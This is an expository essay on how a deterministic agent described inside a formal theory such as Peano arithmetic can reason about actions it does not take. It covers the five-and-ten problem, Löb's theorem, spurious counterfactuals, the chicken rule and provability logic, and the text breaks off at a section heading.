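# Counterfactuals about an agent's own actions in formal theories

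## An agent described inside a theory

A counterfactual about an agent's own action is a claim about what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. Decision theory depends on such claims because calling one option the best means comparing its outcome with what the others would have produced. Someone outside the situation who can try each action in turn can easily make this comparison. It is harder when the agent is a deterministic program, its world is also a program, and a single formal theory describes both. Soares and Fallenstein observe in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that, because a deterministic procedure selects exactly one action, the question of what would happen if it selected another seems ill-defined at first glance. Worse, the theory can usually prove which action the agent takes. Supposing that the agent takes a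 different one then contradicts the theory, and in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, including both that the outcome would be good and that it would be bad.

Some researchers respond by using the first theory to build a consistent second theory, called a counterfactual theory, in which the agent takes the other action. Whether anyone can build one that is useful to a decision-maker depends on some elementary logic.

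### Theories, proofs and models

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference. A proof is a finite sequence of sentences that starts from axioms and proceeds by the rules. A machine must be able to check whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step obeys a rule, so it can also check whether a sequence is a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* sets out in detail. PA has axioms for zero, the successor operation (which takes each number to the next), addition and multiplication. It also has infinitely many induction axioms, under which a property holds of every number if it holds of zero and passes from each number to its successor.

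A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent theory is useless because it proves every sentence. Suppose a theory proves both P and not-P, and let Q be any sentence. From P it follows that P or Q. But not-P rules out P, so Q follows. Logicians call this the principle of explosion, and it causes most of the difficulty with counterfactuals about an agent's own actions.

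Proofs are strings of symbols, and a model is a structure that the symbols could be about: a collection of objects, with an interpretation of the theory's vocabulary, in which all the axioms are true. Since the rules of inference preserve truth, whatever a theory proves is true in every one of its models. The completeness theorem for first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", in which PA is written) gives the converse, that a first-order theory proves every sentence that is true in all its models. This was the main theorem of Gödel's 1929 dissertation, according to Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*. A first-order theory is therefore consistent exactly when it has a model, so one can show that a supposition is coherent by describing a structure in which it is true.

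A consistent theory can have many models, with different sentences true in different models. If the theory neither proves nor refutes a sentence S, then adding either S or not-S as an axiom gives a consistent theory, which has a model. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem guarantees that any consistent theory with enough arithmetic has such a sentence. For example, *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. PA then has a model in which "PA is inconsistent" is true, although nobody could ever write down a proof of a contradiction from PA.

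That model makes a false statement true. From here on, the actual world is the model whose numbers are the ordinary 0, 1, 2 and so on, and in which every program does what it really does. A theory is sound when everything it proves is true in the actual world. Soundness is a stronger condition than consistency. For example, PA with the extra axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent but unsound.

### The agent and the universe as programs

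*What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev 2010), a post on the forum LessWrong, gave the problem the form that later work has mostly kept. The universe is a program U() that takes no input and returns a number, the payoff. It calls the agent, A(), which also takes no input and returns an action. A() has access to the source code of both programs, so it has all the facts about its situation. Its task is to make U() return as large a number as possible.

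*Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) argues that the call to A() inside U() is not an input that could be set to a different value. Replacing each call with the code of A() leaves one long program with no parameters, whose output depends only on its code. U() may also contain a second program that computes the same output as A() from quite different code, such as a predictor's, and a search for the text of A() would miss it.

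Arithmetic can describe all this because programs are text. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out that sentences and proofs can be coded as numbers because they are finite strings of symbols. The same is true of programs and step-by-step records of their runs. "A() = 5" then abbreviates a very long sentence of arithmetic stating that some number codes a complete run of A() ending in the output 5.

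U() contains A() as an ordinary subroutine. A()'s access to its own code needs more explanation, because no text can include a full quotation of itself without being longer than itself. A program can instead include a template with a gap in it and an instruction to fill the gap with a quotation of the template. Carrying out the instruction produces the program's entire text. Programmers call this quining. Kleene's second recursion theorem, on which Soares and Fallenstein rely, generalizes the technique: for any computable task that takes source code as its input, some program performs that task on its own source code.

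The usual test case is the five-and-ten problem. An agent may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and cares only about how much money it gets. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), write the universe as follows:

```
U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5:  return 5
```

The agent should obviously take the $10, but it may not be able to reach that choice by working out what each action would bring. In an informal version in the LessWrong wiki's *5-and-10*, the reasoner supposes that it takes the $5, recalls that it always takes the larger sum, and concludes that $5 must be more than $10. The supposition forced it to give up one of its beliefs, and it wrongly gave up the belief that $10 is more than $5. Demski and Garrabrant also describe a proof-searching agent that takes the $5 by way of Löb's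 theorem (1955). According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), the theorem illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

### Why the theory refutes the other choice

Suppose that A() returns 5, for whatever reason. It may be a bad agent, or a program that consists of the single line "return 5". PA then proves that A() does not return 10, as follows.

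1. Since A() halts, there is a finite record of its run, a list of machine states that begins with the program's starting state and ends with the output 5. Let the number h code that record.
2. To check that h is a correct record, one confirms that the first state is the right one, that each later state follows from its predecessor by the machine's rules, and that the last one contains the output 5. These are calculations with particular numbers, no different in kind from 7 × 8 = 56, and PA proves every correct calculation of this sort.
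3. So PA proves that h codes a complete run of A() with output 5. From this it proves that some number does, which is what "A() = 5" means.
4. PA also proves that A() has at most one output. The starting state is the same for any two complete records, and each state determines the next, so by induction the records agree all the way down. Benson-Tilsen (2014) counts this among the basic theorems that any clear enough encoding makes easy to prove.
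5. From A() = 5 and the uniqueness of the output, PA proves that A() = 10 is false.

Steps 1 to 3 are an instance of the general fact that Q proves every true sentence of the form "there is a number with property P", where P is mechanically checkable. Q is much weaker than PA because it has no induction axioms, and any theory stronger than Q proves these sentences too. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Godel's First Incompleteness Theorem* uses this fact in its proof of the theorem.

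Looking at different models of PA therefore doesn't help, because they differ only on sentences that PA leaves open, and PA proves that A() = 5. This equation holds in every model of PA, including the nonstandard ones that contain a "proof" of PA's inconsistency. Adding A() = 10 as an axiom makes the theory inconsistent, so it has no models. Moving to a stronger theory doesn't help either, because it still proves every theorem of PA.

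The argument requires A() to be an ordinary program that halts. In Slepnev (2011), *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (UDT is updateless decision theory, proposed by Wei Dai), the agent can consult an oracle that answers questions no program can, and the theory then cannot prove which action the agent takes.

PA also proves things that the agent has not had time to prove. The proof above writes out the whole run of A(), so it is longer than the run, and an agent that decides by searching for proofs will not ordinarily find it before acting. Nesov similarly observes that the agent normally cannot prove which options it will not take, so the consequences of each option look to it like a consistent description of a possible world. For the options not taken, the description is in fact inconsistent, and an agent that reasons well about these options can do so because it has not proved that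 it will not take them.

### Two kinds of "if"

An agent of this type searches for theorems of the form "A() = 10 → U() = u" and compares the payoffs. The arrow is the material conditional of classical logic. "P → Q" is false in one case only, when P is true and Q is false, and so it is true whenever P is false. Once PA has refuted A() = 10, it also proves

- A() = 10 → U() = 10,
- A() = 10 → U() = 0,
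- A() = 10 → U() = 1,000,000.

The first of these conditionals also has a legitimate proof, which derives it from the code of U() without looking at A(). But the theorem doesn't show which proof produced it, and Slepnev concedes in his 2011 post that nobody could state exactly what separates the "silly" conditionals from the "serious" ones.

Soares and Fallenstein give an example of a proof-searching procedure that recommends the wrong action. The actions are High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1. The procedure must identify the best action available to an agent whose whole program is "return Low". Starting with the best outcome and working down, it checks for each action whether PA proves that the action leads to that outcome. If it tries Med before High, it finds a proof that Med leads to 3, because PA proves that the agent does not choose Med, and it therefore recommends Med.

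Requiring the conditionals to be true rather than provable does not solve this problem. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post imagined a universe that returns 1000 if the agent returns 1, and 5 otherwise. Suppose the agent is almost certain that returning 1 yields 1 and that returning 2 yields 5, so it returns 2. Both beliefs are then true, the first because its "if" clause is false, but the agent gets 5 instead of 1000.

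Conditional probability also fails when an agent is certain it will not take the ten. The agent assigns that action probability zero, so the expected payoff given that action is zero divided by zero, as Demski and Garrabrant note. This leaves the payoff undefined, rather than allowing too many answers as the material conditional did.

Ordinary counterfactuals behave differently from material conditionals. Take a match that nobody ever strikes. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true, and "if I had struck this match, it would have turned to ice" seems false, but both material conditionals are true because the match is never struck. A comment on the forum post *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* attributes the whole five-and-ten problem to using a "logical-if" where the reasoning requires a "counterfactual-if". That diagnosis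 seems largely right, but we still need an account of the "counterfactual-if" that works inside a formal theory.

The most popular account in philosophy goes back to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. Roughly, a counterfactual is true when its "then" clause holds in the closest possible worlds where its "if" clause holds, and Lewis took closeness to be similarity to the actual world. The closest worlds in which I strike the match still have oxygen and a dry match, so the match lights. This gives one answer to a puzzle that Nelson Goodman raised in 1947. When we evaluate a counterfactual, we hold some background facts fixed and give up others, and it is hard to specify which without using counterfactuals again. The reasoner who decided that $5 must be more than $10 ran into this puzzle when it held a fact about itself fixed and gave up arithmetic.

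The exact definition in Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) has two clauses. "If P were the case, Q would be the case" is true if and only if either

- there is no accessible world (no world that counts as possible in the relevant sense) where P holds, or
- some accessible world where P and Q both hold is closer than any accessible world where P holds and Q does not.

The second clause determines whether the counterfactual about the match is true, but it never applies to the agent. If the possible worlds are the models of PA, then A() = 10 holds in none of them, and the first clause makes every counterfactual with that antecedent true. It is then true that the agent would have received $10 had it taken the ten, and also true that it would have received nothing. The account gives these counterfactuals the same truth values as the material conditional does, and a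 better measure of similarity could not change them, since there are no worlds with A() = 10 to rank.

The program A() returns 5 in every possible world, because its output is a fact of arithmetic. There are possible worlds in which the agent takes the ten-dollar bill, perhaps because a cosmic ray has flipped a bit in its memory, but in those worlds the hardware has stopped running A(). Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the agent needs "counterlogicals", conditionals with logically impossible "if" clauses, and that this rules out most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning. Philosophers call the wider class of conditionals whose "if" clause could not have been true "counterpossibles".

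### Three demands on a solution

A comment on Slepnev's 2011 post described the hoped-for result as a way to obtain counterfactual worlds, in the form of consistent formal theories, from any theory that has the actual world as a model. For an agent that actually takes the five, this means finding a consistent theory that contains A() = 10 and resembles the original closely enough to be informative.

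The alternative theory must be consistent. PA alone refutes A() = 10 once the code of A() is written out, so a consistent theory in which A() = 10 must omit part of arithmetic, part of the description of the agent, or the link between the two.

The payoff must be definite, meaning that the theory proves U() = u for exactly one number u. Consistency alone is easy to get by removing enough from the theory. For example, a theory that omits the code of both A() and U() and keeps only the sentence A() = 10 is consistent. But the payoff is 10 in some of its models and 0 in others, so an agent cannot use the theory to compare options.

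The payoff must also be the right one. Everybody agrees that it is 10 in the five-and-ten problem, but people disagree about Newcomb's problem, which Nesov uses as his example. One box holds $1,000. A second box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor has computed that the agent will take only the second box, and is otherwise empty. The predictor's code looks nothing like A() but has the same output. Suppose the agent takes only the second box and gets $1,000,000. There are two ways to work out what it would have received by taking both. If only the visible call to A() is changed, the predictor still fills the second box and the payoff is $1,001,000. If the predictor's output is changed as well, the payoff is $1,000. Either way, the resulting theory can be consistent and give a definite payoff. Nesov holds that the agent's decision governs the prediction as much as the action, so the correct payoff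 is $1,000. Many decision theorists would choose $1,001,000, judging by the view Soares and Fallenstein report about a related case, that an agent should defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself.

Logic does not settle that dispute. Even where the right payoff is obvious, as with the two bills, it is obvious to someone outside the problem who has already separated the agent from the rest of the universe, leaving a hole where the agent fits. Demski and Garrabrant call this separation "most of the work".

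## How an agent proves that the better choice is worse

With Löb's theorem, PA can prove what an agent does without following the agent's run step by step. A proof that recorded the whole run would always be too long for a proof-searching agent to finish before acting, but these proofs are much shorter, and the agent may find one in time to use it. The agent can then prove "If I take the ten, I get nothing," and it takes the five because of that proof.

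A conditional like this is a spurious counterfactual, meaning that it is provable but holds only because the agent does not take the action in its antecedent. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) writes that its truth seems accidental, or at least irrelevant to the decision, because it does not come from any relationship between the universe and agents that take the action.

### An agent that takes the ten by default

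Demski and Garrabrant put the following agent into the five-and-ten universe:

```
A():
    for a long but limited time, search for proofs of sentences of the form
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds a proof with x > y: return 5
    else: return 10
```

The design looks cautious because the agent takes the ten by default, which is the right answer, and switches only if it proves that the five pays more. Since U() returns 10 when the agent takes the ten, one would expect no such proof to exist.

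Let S be the sentence

- if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0.

Here x is 5 and y is 0, so a proof of S would make the agent return 5, and PA does prove S.

### Löb's theorem

Write □S for the sentence of arithmetic which states that PA proves S, or more exactly that some number codes a proof of S. Since PA is sound, "□S → S" is true for every sentence S, and one might expect PA to prove it for every S as well. Löb's theorem rules this out:

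- If PA proves □S → S, then PA proves S.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if S is provable, then S" only for sentences S that it also proves. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which implies that no consistent extension of PA by a single axiom can prove its own consistency.

1. Suppose PA proves □S → S. Let T be PA with not-S as an extra axiom.
2. T proves not-S, so it also proves that PA does not prove S.
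3. If T were inconsistent, PA could derive a contradiction from not-S, and would therefore prove S. This argument is elementary enough to carry out within T. Since T proves that PA does not prove S, it follows that T proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T is inconsistent.
5. PA therefore derives a contradiction from not-S, which means that PA proves S.

Löb's 1955 paper answered a question from the logician Leon Henkin. Gödel had constructed a sentence that states its own unprovability, and Henkin asked about a sentence H that states its own provability. PA trivially proves "□H → H", so by Löb's theorem it also proves H. A proof of H would make H true because H states that it is provable. A proof of S, the sentence about the two bills, would also make S true, but because the agent reacts to the proof.

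### The derivation

The following steps use only the source code of A() and U() and elementary logic, so PA can carry out steps 1 to 5.

1. Suppose that PA proves S.
2. The agent's search then finds a proof of S. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent returns 5, so A() = 5.
3. By the code of U(), it follows that U() = 5. The conditional "if A() = 5 then U() = 5" is therefore true.
4. A() has only one output, so A() = 10 is false. The conditional "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" is therefore true as well, like every material conditional with a false "if" clause.
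5. Both parts of S hold. Without the supposition in step 1, this shows that PA proves □S → S.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.

Since S has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant write that the reasoning "sounds circular, but sadly, is logically correct". It sounds circular because steps 1 to 5 assume that S has a proof. Those steps show only that S would be true if it had a proof, and Löb's theorem then gives S without that assumption.

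Step 2 leaves out the limit on the agent's search time. S may have a proof but none short enough for the agent to find. If the agent searches proofs of up to N symbols, the argument has to start from "S has a proof of at most N symbols" and use a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Demski and Garrabrant state that a long enough search is sufficient, but they don't say how long. Roughly, this works because N appears in the proof of S only as a written number, which takes about as many symbols as N has digits. When N is large, the proof is therefore far shorter than N symbols, and the search finds it.

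### What the derivation needs

The argument requires the agent to search long enough to find a proof of S. If it stops too early, it takes the ten by default, so a shorter search gives it a better outcome in this problem. The agent must also act on the proof it finds, because step 2 infers its action from the proof's existence. PA must be able to derive both facts from the agent's code, because otherwise it could not prove □S → S.

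The agent must also compare actions. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, contrasts such an agent with one that has a fixed goal, such as a payoff of at least 7, and takes an action only after proving that the action achieves the goal. The fixed-goal agent never relies on a conditional about an action it does not take. When it acts, the "if" clause of its theorem becomes true, so it achieves the goal. However, it settles for 7 when it could have more. Fallenstein shows that the problem returns for an agent that has a fallback action and switches when it proves another action better. Demski and Garrabrant's agent has this structure, with the ten as its fallback.

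Something must also favor the five over the ten. Otherwise a parallel argument would prove that the agent takes the ten, and PA would contradict itself. Demski and Garrabrant's agent has this asymmetry built in, because finding a proof can only lead it to take the five. They admit this is a slight cheat. For agents that treat the two actions alike, the order of the proof search can create the asymmetry.

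Benson-Tilsen works out how this happens for an agent that can ask an oracle whether PA proves a given sentence, which removes the complication about time limits. For each action, the agent goes down an ordered list of possible payoffs until it reaches a payoff u for which PA proves "if I take this action, the payoff is u", and it records u. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

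The recorded payoff is always either the true one or the one at the top of the list. If PA proves a wrong payoff for an action, it also proves the true one, and so proves that the agent does not take the action. PA then proves every conditional about that action, including the one with the payoff at the top of the list.

Suppose the possible payoffs from the two bills are 0, 5 and 10, the list for the ten begins with 0, and the list for the five begins with 5. If PA proved that the agent does not take the ten, the agent would record 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, and would take the five. PA proves all this, so it proves that if "A() ≠ 10" is provable, then A() ≠ 10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A() ≠ 10, and the agent takes the five. If ties go to the ten, Benson-Tilsen's general result implies that the agent takes the five exactly when the ten's list begins with 0 and the five's list begins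 with 5 or 10.

If both lists instead start with 10, PA does not prove that the agent leaves the ten. Such a proof would make the agent record 10 for the ten and take it, so PA would have proved a falsehood, which is impossible because PA is sound. Benson-Tilsen shows that putting the highest possible payoff first for every action is the only order that guarantees the best choice to an agent that knows only the available actions and the possible payoffs. He compares this to the chicken rule, under which the agent takes any action that it proves it will not take.

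Trying the best outcome first did not stop the procedure from recommending Med to an agent whose whole program was "return Low". That agent's action did not depend on what the procedure found, so a proof that the agent would not choose Med could not lead it to choose Med and contradict the proof. Slepnev's 2010 agent, described in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, does act on its own findings and has a similar protection. It collects all the theorems it can find within a length limit, then takes the action with the highest payoff in any of them. If it derived a contradiction from "A() = 10", it could also derive an arbitrarily high payoff for the ten, so it would take the ten and show that PA was inconsistent.

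### True beliefs and a bad choice

The agent that takes the five has no false beliefs, because PA is sound and so everything the agent has proved, including S, is true. It also predicts its own payoff correctly. Its mistake is to treat "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" as information about what the ten would have paid, when that conditional is true only because the agent takes the five. The forum post *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* objects that the agent should not infer the payoff in a counterfactual from its own decision.

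More searching would not correct the error. The agent might also prove "if A() = 10 then U() = 10", which follows from the code of U() alone, but that theorem doesn't contradict S. Together, the two statements imply only that the agent does not take the ten, which is true. A stronger theory would not help, because Löb's theorem applies to it as well. Experience would not help either, because the agent takes the five, receives the $5 it expected, and never observes what would happen if it took the ten.

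People can have equally strange beliefs about actions they will not take. In a comment on abramdemski and Garrabrant (2018), *Decision Theory*, the forum version of *Embedded Agency*, Demski imagines someone who knows they will take the $10 and thinks they would have to be blind to take the $5. This absurd belief is harmless because it concerns the worse option, whereas the formal agent's absurd belief concerns the better option and keeps it from taking the $10.

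Demski and Garrabrant argue that the problem can remain even if the agent is never completely certain of its action. An agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong within that 95 percent. The agent's uncertainty may also come from possibilities that are irrelevant to the choice. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It correctly expects that if it went right, it would also be insane and suffer other bad consequences. If it goes left only for this reason, it has learned nothing about the path on the right.

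In the same comments, a user named Gurkenglas offered a more careful version. The agent chooses a probability p of taking the ten, which can be tiny but not zero, and looks for a proof that its expected payoff is a particular linear function of p. Suppose it proved that the payoff was 5 − 5p, as S would imply. It would then make p as small as possible, but its actual expected payoff would be 5 + 5p. The theorem would still be false after the agent acted on it, so the Löbian argument would fail.

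Garrabrant answered with an example in which the agent has a twin. Each chooses between the two bills, and a checker pays them nothing if their choices differ. Because they run the same code, the agent can prove that they act alike, which gives a payoff of 5 + 5p. It may also prove by Löb's theorem that its twin takes the five, which gives a payoff of 5 − 5p. If the agent defaults to the five when its proofs disagree, both take the five, so what it proved about the twin is true. Gurkenglas replied that the twin also has a tiny chance of doing something else, so neither proof would go through. Garrabrant's example still identifies a weakness in the proposal, because the agent's uncertainty about itself protects it only if that uncertainty extends to everything that computes the same decision.

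### From an informal puzzle to a deliberate deception

The question is older than the formal agents. In the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher (2009) described an agent in a deterministic virtual world that can move right to reach some fruit or left and fall off a cliff. The agent works out that it would fall if it moved left, so it moves right. Drescher pointed out that this reasoning about an action that never happens is what ensures that it never happens. He called the relation involved "would be-if" and said that he was not presenting a formal theory of it. In the spurious proof, reasoning about an action also ensures that the agent does not take it, but the rejected action is the better one.

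In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (December 2011), Slepnev warned that an agent searching for proofs without a length limit might stop at a "silly" counterfactual. By acting on it, the agent could make its "if" clause false and so make the counterfactual true. Slepnev, under the username cousin_it, gave a worked example on 25 March 2012 in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012). He credits Benja Fallenstein as the first to point out that spurious proofs are a problem for updateless decision theory, and writes that Nesov and another user, orthonormal, had asked for a formal version.

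Slepnev's agent does not search for proofs at first. It receives one from elsewhere, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. In his first attempt the proof P had to contain statements about A(P), and so about itself, which would have made it longer than itself. He therefore had a separate program, Q(), generate the proof:

```
U():
    if A(Q()) = 1: return 5
    else: return 10

A(P):
    if P is a valid proof, for some action a and payoff u, that
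        "if A(Q()) = a then U() = u, and if A(Q()) ≠ a then U() ≤ u":
            return a
    else: decide by some other method
```

U() returns 5 if the agent takes action 1 and 10 otherwise. Let X be the sentence "if A(Q()) = 1 then U() = 5, and if A(Q()) ≠ 1 then U() ≤ 5". The program Q() searches through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, then gives that proof to the agent. If X is provable, Q() finds the proof, the agent accepts it and returns 1, U() returns 5, and X is true. The theory can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q() therefore finds a proof, and the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10. Because Q() has no time limit, this derivation doesn't need the bounded version of Löb's theorem.

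The agent's validity check does not protect it, because the proof is valid. In a comment on the post, Nesov explains that Q() differs from an ordinary proof search only in that it rejects natural proofs, which derive the payoffs from what the universe does, and continues until it finds the spurious one.

cousin_it was more troubled by the thought that someone might build a bad proof searcher by accident. Suppose the universe carries out a long computation before it pays the 10. The natural proof that the other action is better has to deal with that computation, so it becomes longer. The spurious proof can ignore it and stays about the same length. A searcher that looks first at actions likely to have short proofs may then reach the spurious one first. If the long computation ends with a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the same searcher may choose correctly, but for a spurious reason.

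Demski and Garrabrant make a similar claim about an agent that tries short proofs first and takes whichever action the first proof favors. In the simple universe this agent takes the ten, because the natural proof is very short. They argue that in an equivalent universe that is harder to predict, the shortest proof will be spurious.

Turning that argument into a full proof is harder. Orthonormal asked whether someone could write a universe that would fool an agent which searches proofs in order of length, and Slepnev answered that he did not know. Another commenter, gRR, tried several universes that search for proofs themselves. In one of these the spurious sentence was provable, but gRR conceded that it would have been provable for any agent. That universe gave no agent more than 5, so the agent no longer had a better choice. Slepnev had already explained the difficulty in the comments on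 his 2011 post. He could adjust the formal theory to make some proofs longer than others, so any guarantee of good behavior would depend on the exact order in which the agent searches proofs, and nobody knew how to reason formally about that order.

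## Models of arithmetic as alternative worlds

One way to prevent an agent from stopping at a spurious proof is to change the agent, but not the theory, so that no such proof exists. In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves spurious conditionals about taking the ten because it refutes A() = 10. If PA refuted neither A() = 5 nor A() = 10, it could prove at most one payoff for taking the ten, because two different payoffs would together refute A() = 10. By the completeness theorem, PA would also have a model in which the agent takes the ten and another in which it takes the five. These models could serve as the alternative worlds that are missing when the agent is an ordinary program.

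### The chicken rule

In a comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Nesov recalls how he stated the necessary change in April 2011: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". It became known as the chicken rule, after the game in which two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Slepnev's post gives it to the following agent:

```
A():
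    for each action a, in a fixed order:
        if PA proves "A() ≠ a": return a
    for each action a:
        find a payoff u such that PA proves "A() = a → U() = u"
        if there is none: give up
    return the action with the highest payoff found
```

The agent takes any action that PA proves it will not take. This looks perverse, but the situation never arises:

1. Suppose PA refutes at least one action, and let a be the first refuted action in the agent's order.
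2. The agent finds that PA proves A() ≠ a, and it returns a.
3. PA has then proved a false sentence. Since PA is sound, this is impossible, so PA refutes none of the actions.

Slepnev first wrote that a refuted action would make the theory inconsistent, and readers corrected this to "unsound". To see the difference, suppose the agent checks the five before the ten. If PA proved A() ≠ 5, it could also prove that this proof exists, and then prove from the agent's code that A() = 5. PA would be inconsistent, so assuming its consistency is enough to rule out a refutation of the five. Refuting the ten would lead to a contradiction in the same way only if PA could also prove that the agent had found no refutation of the five. That would mean proving that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do. A commenter on the post showed that if PA refuted the ten, then PA with the extra axiom "PA is consistent"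 would be inconsistent.

A consistent but unsound theory can refute the ten. One example is PA with the extra axiom "PA is inconsistent". This theory proves that it is inconsistent, and hence that it refutes the five. It therefore proves that the agent takes the five, and so refutes the ten. An agent using this theory finds no refutation of the five, finds the refutation of the ten, and takes the ten.

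A small change to the agent makes the consistency of PA sufficient for every action to have a model in which the agent takes it. The agent now goes through all proofs in order, rather than checking the actions one by one, and takes the first action it sees refuted. Suppose the first refutation it finds is a proof of A() ≠ a. PA can confirm by a finite calculation that this proof is valid and that no earlier proof refutes any action, so PA also proves A() = a and is inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it refutes none of this agent's actions, and each action has such a model.

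PA with the extra axiom A() = a is then a counterfactual theory for the action a. It has a definite payoff whenever PA proves some conditional A() = a → U() = u. In Slepnev's example, Newcomb's problem, the universe calls A() twice, once to fill the second box and once to pay the agent. From this code alone, PA proves that taking only the second box pays $1,000,000 and that taking both pays $1,000. It proves no other payoff for either action, since it could then prove that the agent does not take that action. The agent therefore takes only the second box. Because both calls are to A(), the predictor's output changes together with the action, as Nesov's view of the problem requires.

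In other universes, the agent gives up because PA does not prove what payoff some action would give. Slepnev hoped that the universes in which the agent succeeds would roughly match the "fair" problems, those where the payoff depends only on what the agent does. He admitted he had no strong argument for this. A universe that rewards one particular algorithm, regardless of what it returns, would be unfair.

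### Why the agent needs an oracle

No ordinary program can follow the chicken rule with an unlimited search. Suppose one did and returned 10. PA would prove from the record of the run that A() = 10 and therefore A() ≠ 5, so the rule would have made the program return 5 instead.

In practice, a search for a proof that does not exist never ends. Slepnev therefore gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether a given program ever halts. The agent asks it about a program that searches for a proof of A() ≠ 5 and halts if it finds one. If the oracle answers "no", there is no such proof.

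The oracle is also why PA can no longer prove what the agent does by following its run, which now includes the oracle's answers. PA can prove that a "yes" is correct by checking the proof in question. But a "no" means that some sentence has no proof in PA, which implies that PA is consistent, so PA cannot prove that a "no" is correct.

One commenter doubted that a halting oracle could answer questions about programs that consult the oracle. Slepnev replied that the agent asks only whether an ordinary proof search ends. The search looks for proofs of sentences that mention the oracle, so the theory needs some axioms about the oracle. He thought it would be enough to assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

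Without an oracle, an agent can still apply the rule to a limited search. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2012) explains how this works in Newcomb's problem. Let L be a length within which PA can prove both natural conditionals, the ones that follow from the universe's code. An agent that reads every proof up to length L will find both. But it might also find, within the same length, a spurious proof that taking one box pays nothing. Combined with the natural proof, this would refute taking one box, and the combined proof would be only a little longer than 2L. So before deciding, the agent reads all proofs up to that greater length and takes any action that it finds refuted. If PA is sound, it finds none, so there was no spurious proof of length L or less.

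The agent then chooses as the oracle agent would, but its designer has to know L. A commenter pointed out that the search limit is part of the agent's code, so raising the limit could lengthen proofs about the agent and thus raise L as well. Vladimir_Nesov agreed, and his method needs a value of L that still holds after the limit is raised. Newcomb's problem has such a value because the natural proofs do not involve examining the agent's code.

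The bounded agent chooses well, but it is an ordinary program that halts, so it makes the same choice in every model of PA. No model can therefore serve as an alternative world in which it chooses differently.

### Worlds with proofs that do not exist

When the oracle agent faces the two bills and checks the five first, it takes the ten, but PA has a model in which it takes the five. The axioms of arithmetic and the code of both programs are the same in that model, so the different output must come from something else in it.

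In every model where the agent takes the five, some number codes a "proof" that it does not, because only the chicken rule can make the agent take the five. Comparing payoffs cannot lead to that choice, since PA proves that the natural conditionals have proofs, and so in every model the agent can find that the ten pays 10 and the five pays 5. If it also found some other payoff, the model would contain a refutation of an action, and the agent would have acted on that refutation before comparing payoffs.

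In the actual world, PA has no proof of A() ≠ 5, so the number that codes one in the model must be nonstandard. Models of PA can contain nonstandard numbers, which come after all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. Such a number can satisfy the formula for "x codes a proof of A() ≠ 5" even though nobody could write the proof out, because its length is nonstandard too. The sentence "PA proves A() ≠ 5" means that some number satisfies this formula, so it is true in the model. The model's oracle therefore answers "yes", and the agent takes the five.

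Which models have the agent taking the five depends on the order in which it checks the actions. If it checks the five first, it takes the five in exactly those models where "PA is inconsistent" is true. If it checks the ten first, it takes the five in exactly those models where PA is consistent but there is a "proof" in PA that PA is inconsistent. In the actual world, the agent takes the ten whichever action it checks first.

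### Provability logic

Arguments about what PA proves about its own proofs are easier to follow in provability logic. The standard system, GL (for Gödel and Löb), adds the symbol □, for "PA proves", to the logic of "and", "or" and "not". GL has two axiom schemes beyond ordinary propositional logic:

- □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q), meaning that PA can combine its theorems;
- □(□P → P) → □P, which is Löb's theorem stated inside the logic.

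GL also has a rule for inferring □P from a theorem P. *Arithmetical completeness for some extensions of the pure logic of necessitation* (2024) cites Robert Solovay's theorem that GL captures exactly the general laws of provability for any theory whose theorems of the form "some number has this checkable property" are all true. PA is such a theory.

Fallenstein's tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how to turn an agent with an oracle into a formula of GL. Each question to the oracle becomes a □. For the chicken agent that checks the five first, let F stand for A() = 5. The agent takes the five exactly when PA refutes that action, so

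- F ↔ □¬F.

F appears on both sides, but on the right only inside a box, so the fixed point theorem of provability logic gives an equivalent formula without F. Here that formula is □⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction, which means that PA is inconsistent. We can check this by substituting □⊥ for F. The right-hand side becomes □¬□⊥, which means that PA proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem this holds only if PA is inconsistent.

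Fallenstein tentatively adds that one can compute both the equivalent formula and whether it is true. An ordinary program could then compute what an agent with an oracle would do, at least when a formula of this kind describes the agent and its universe.

### When an action leads to an outcome

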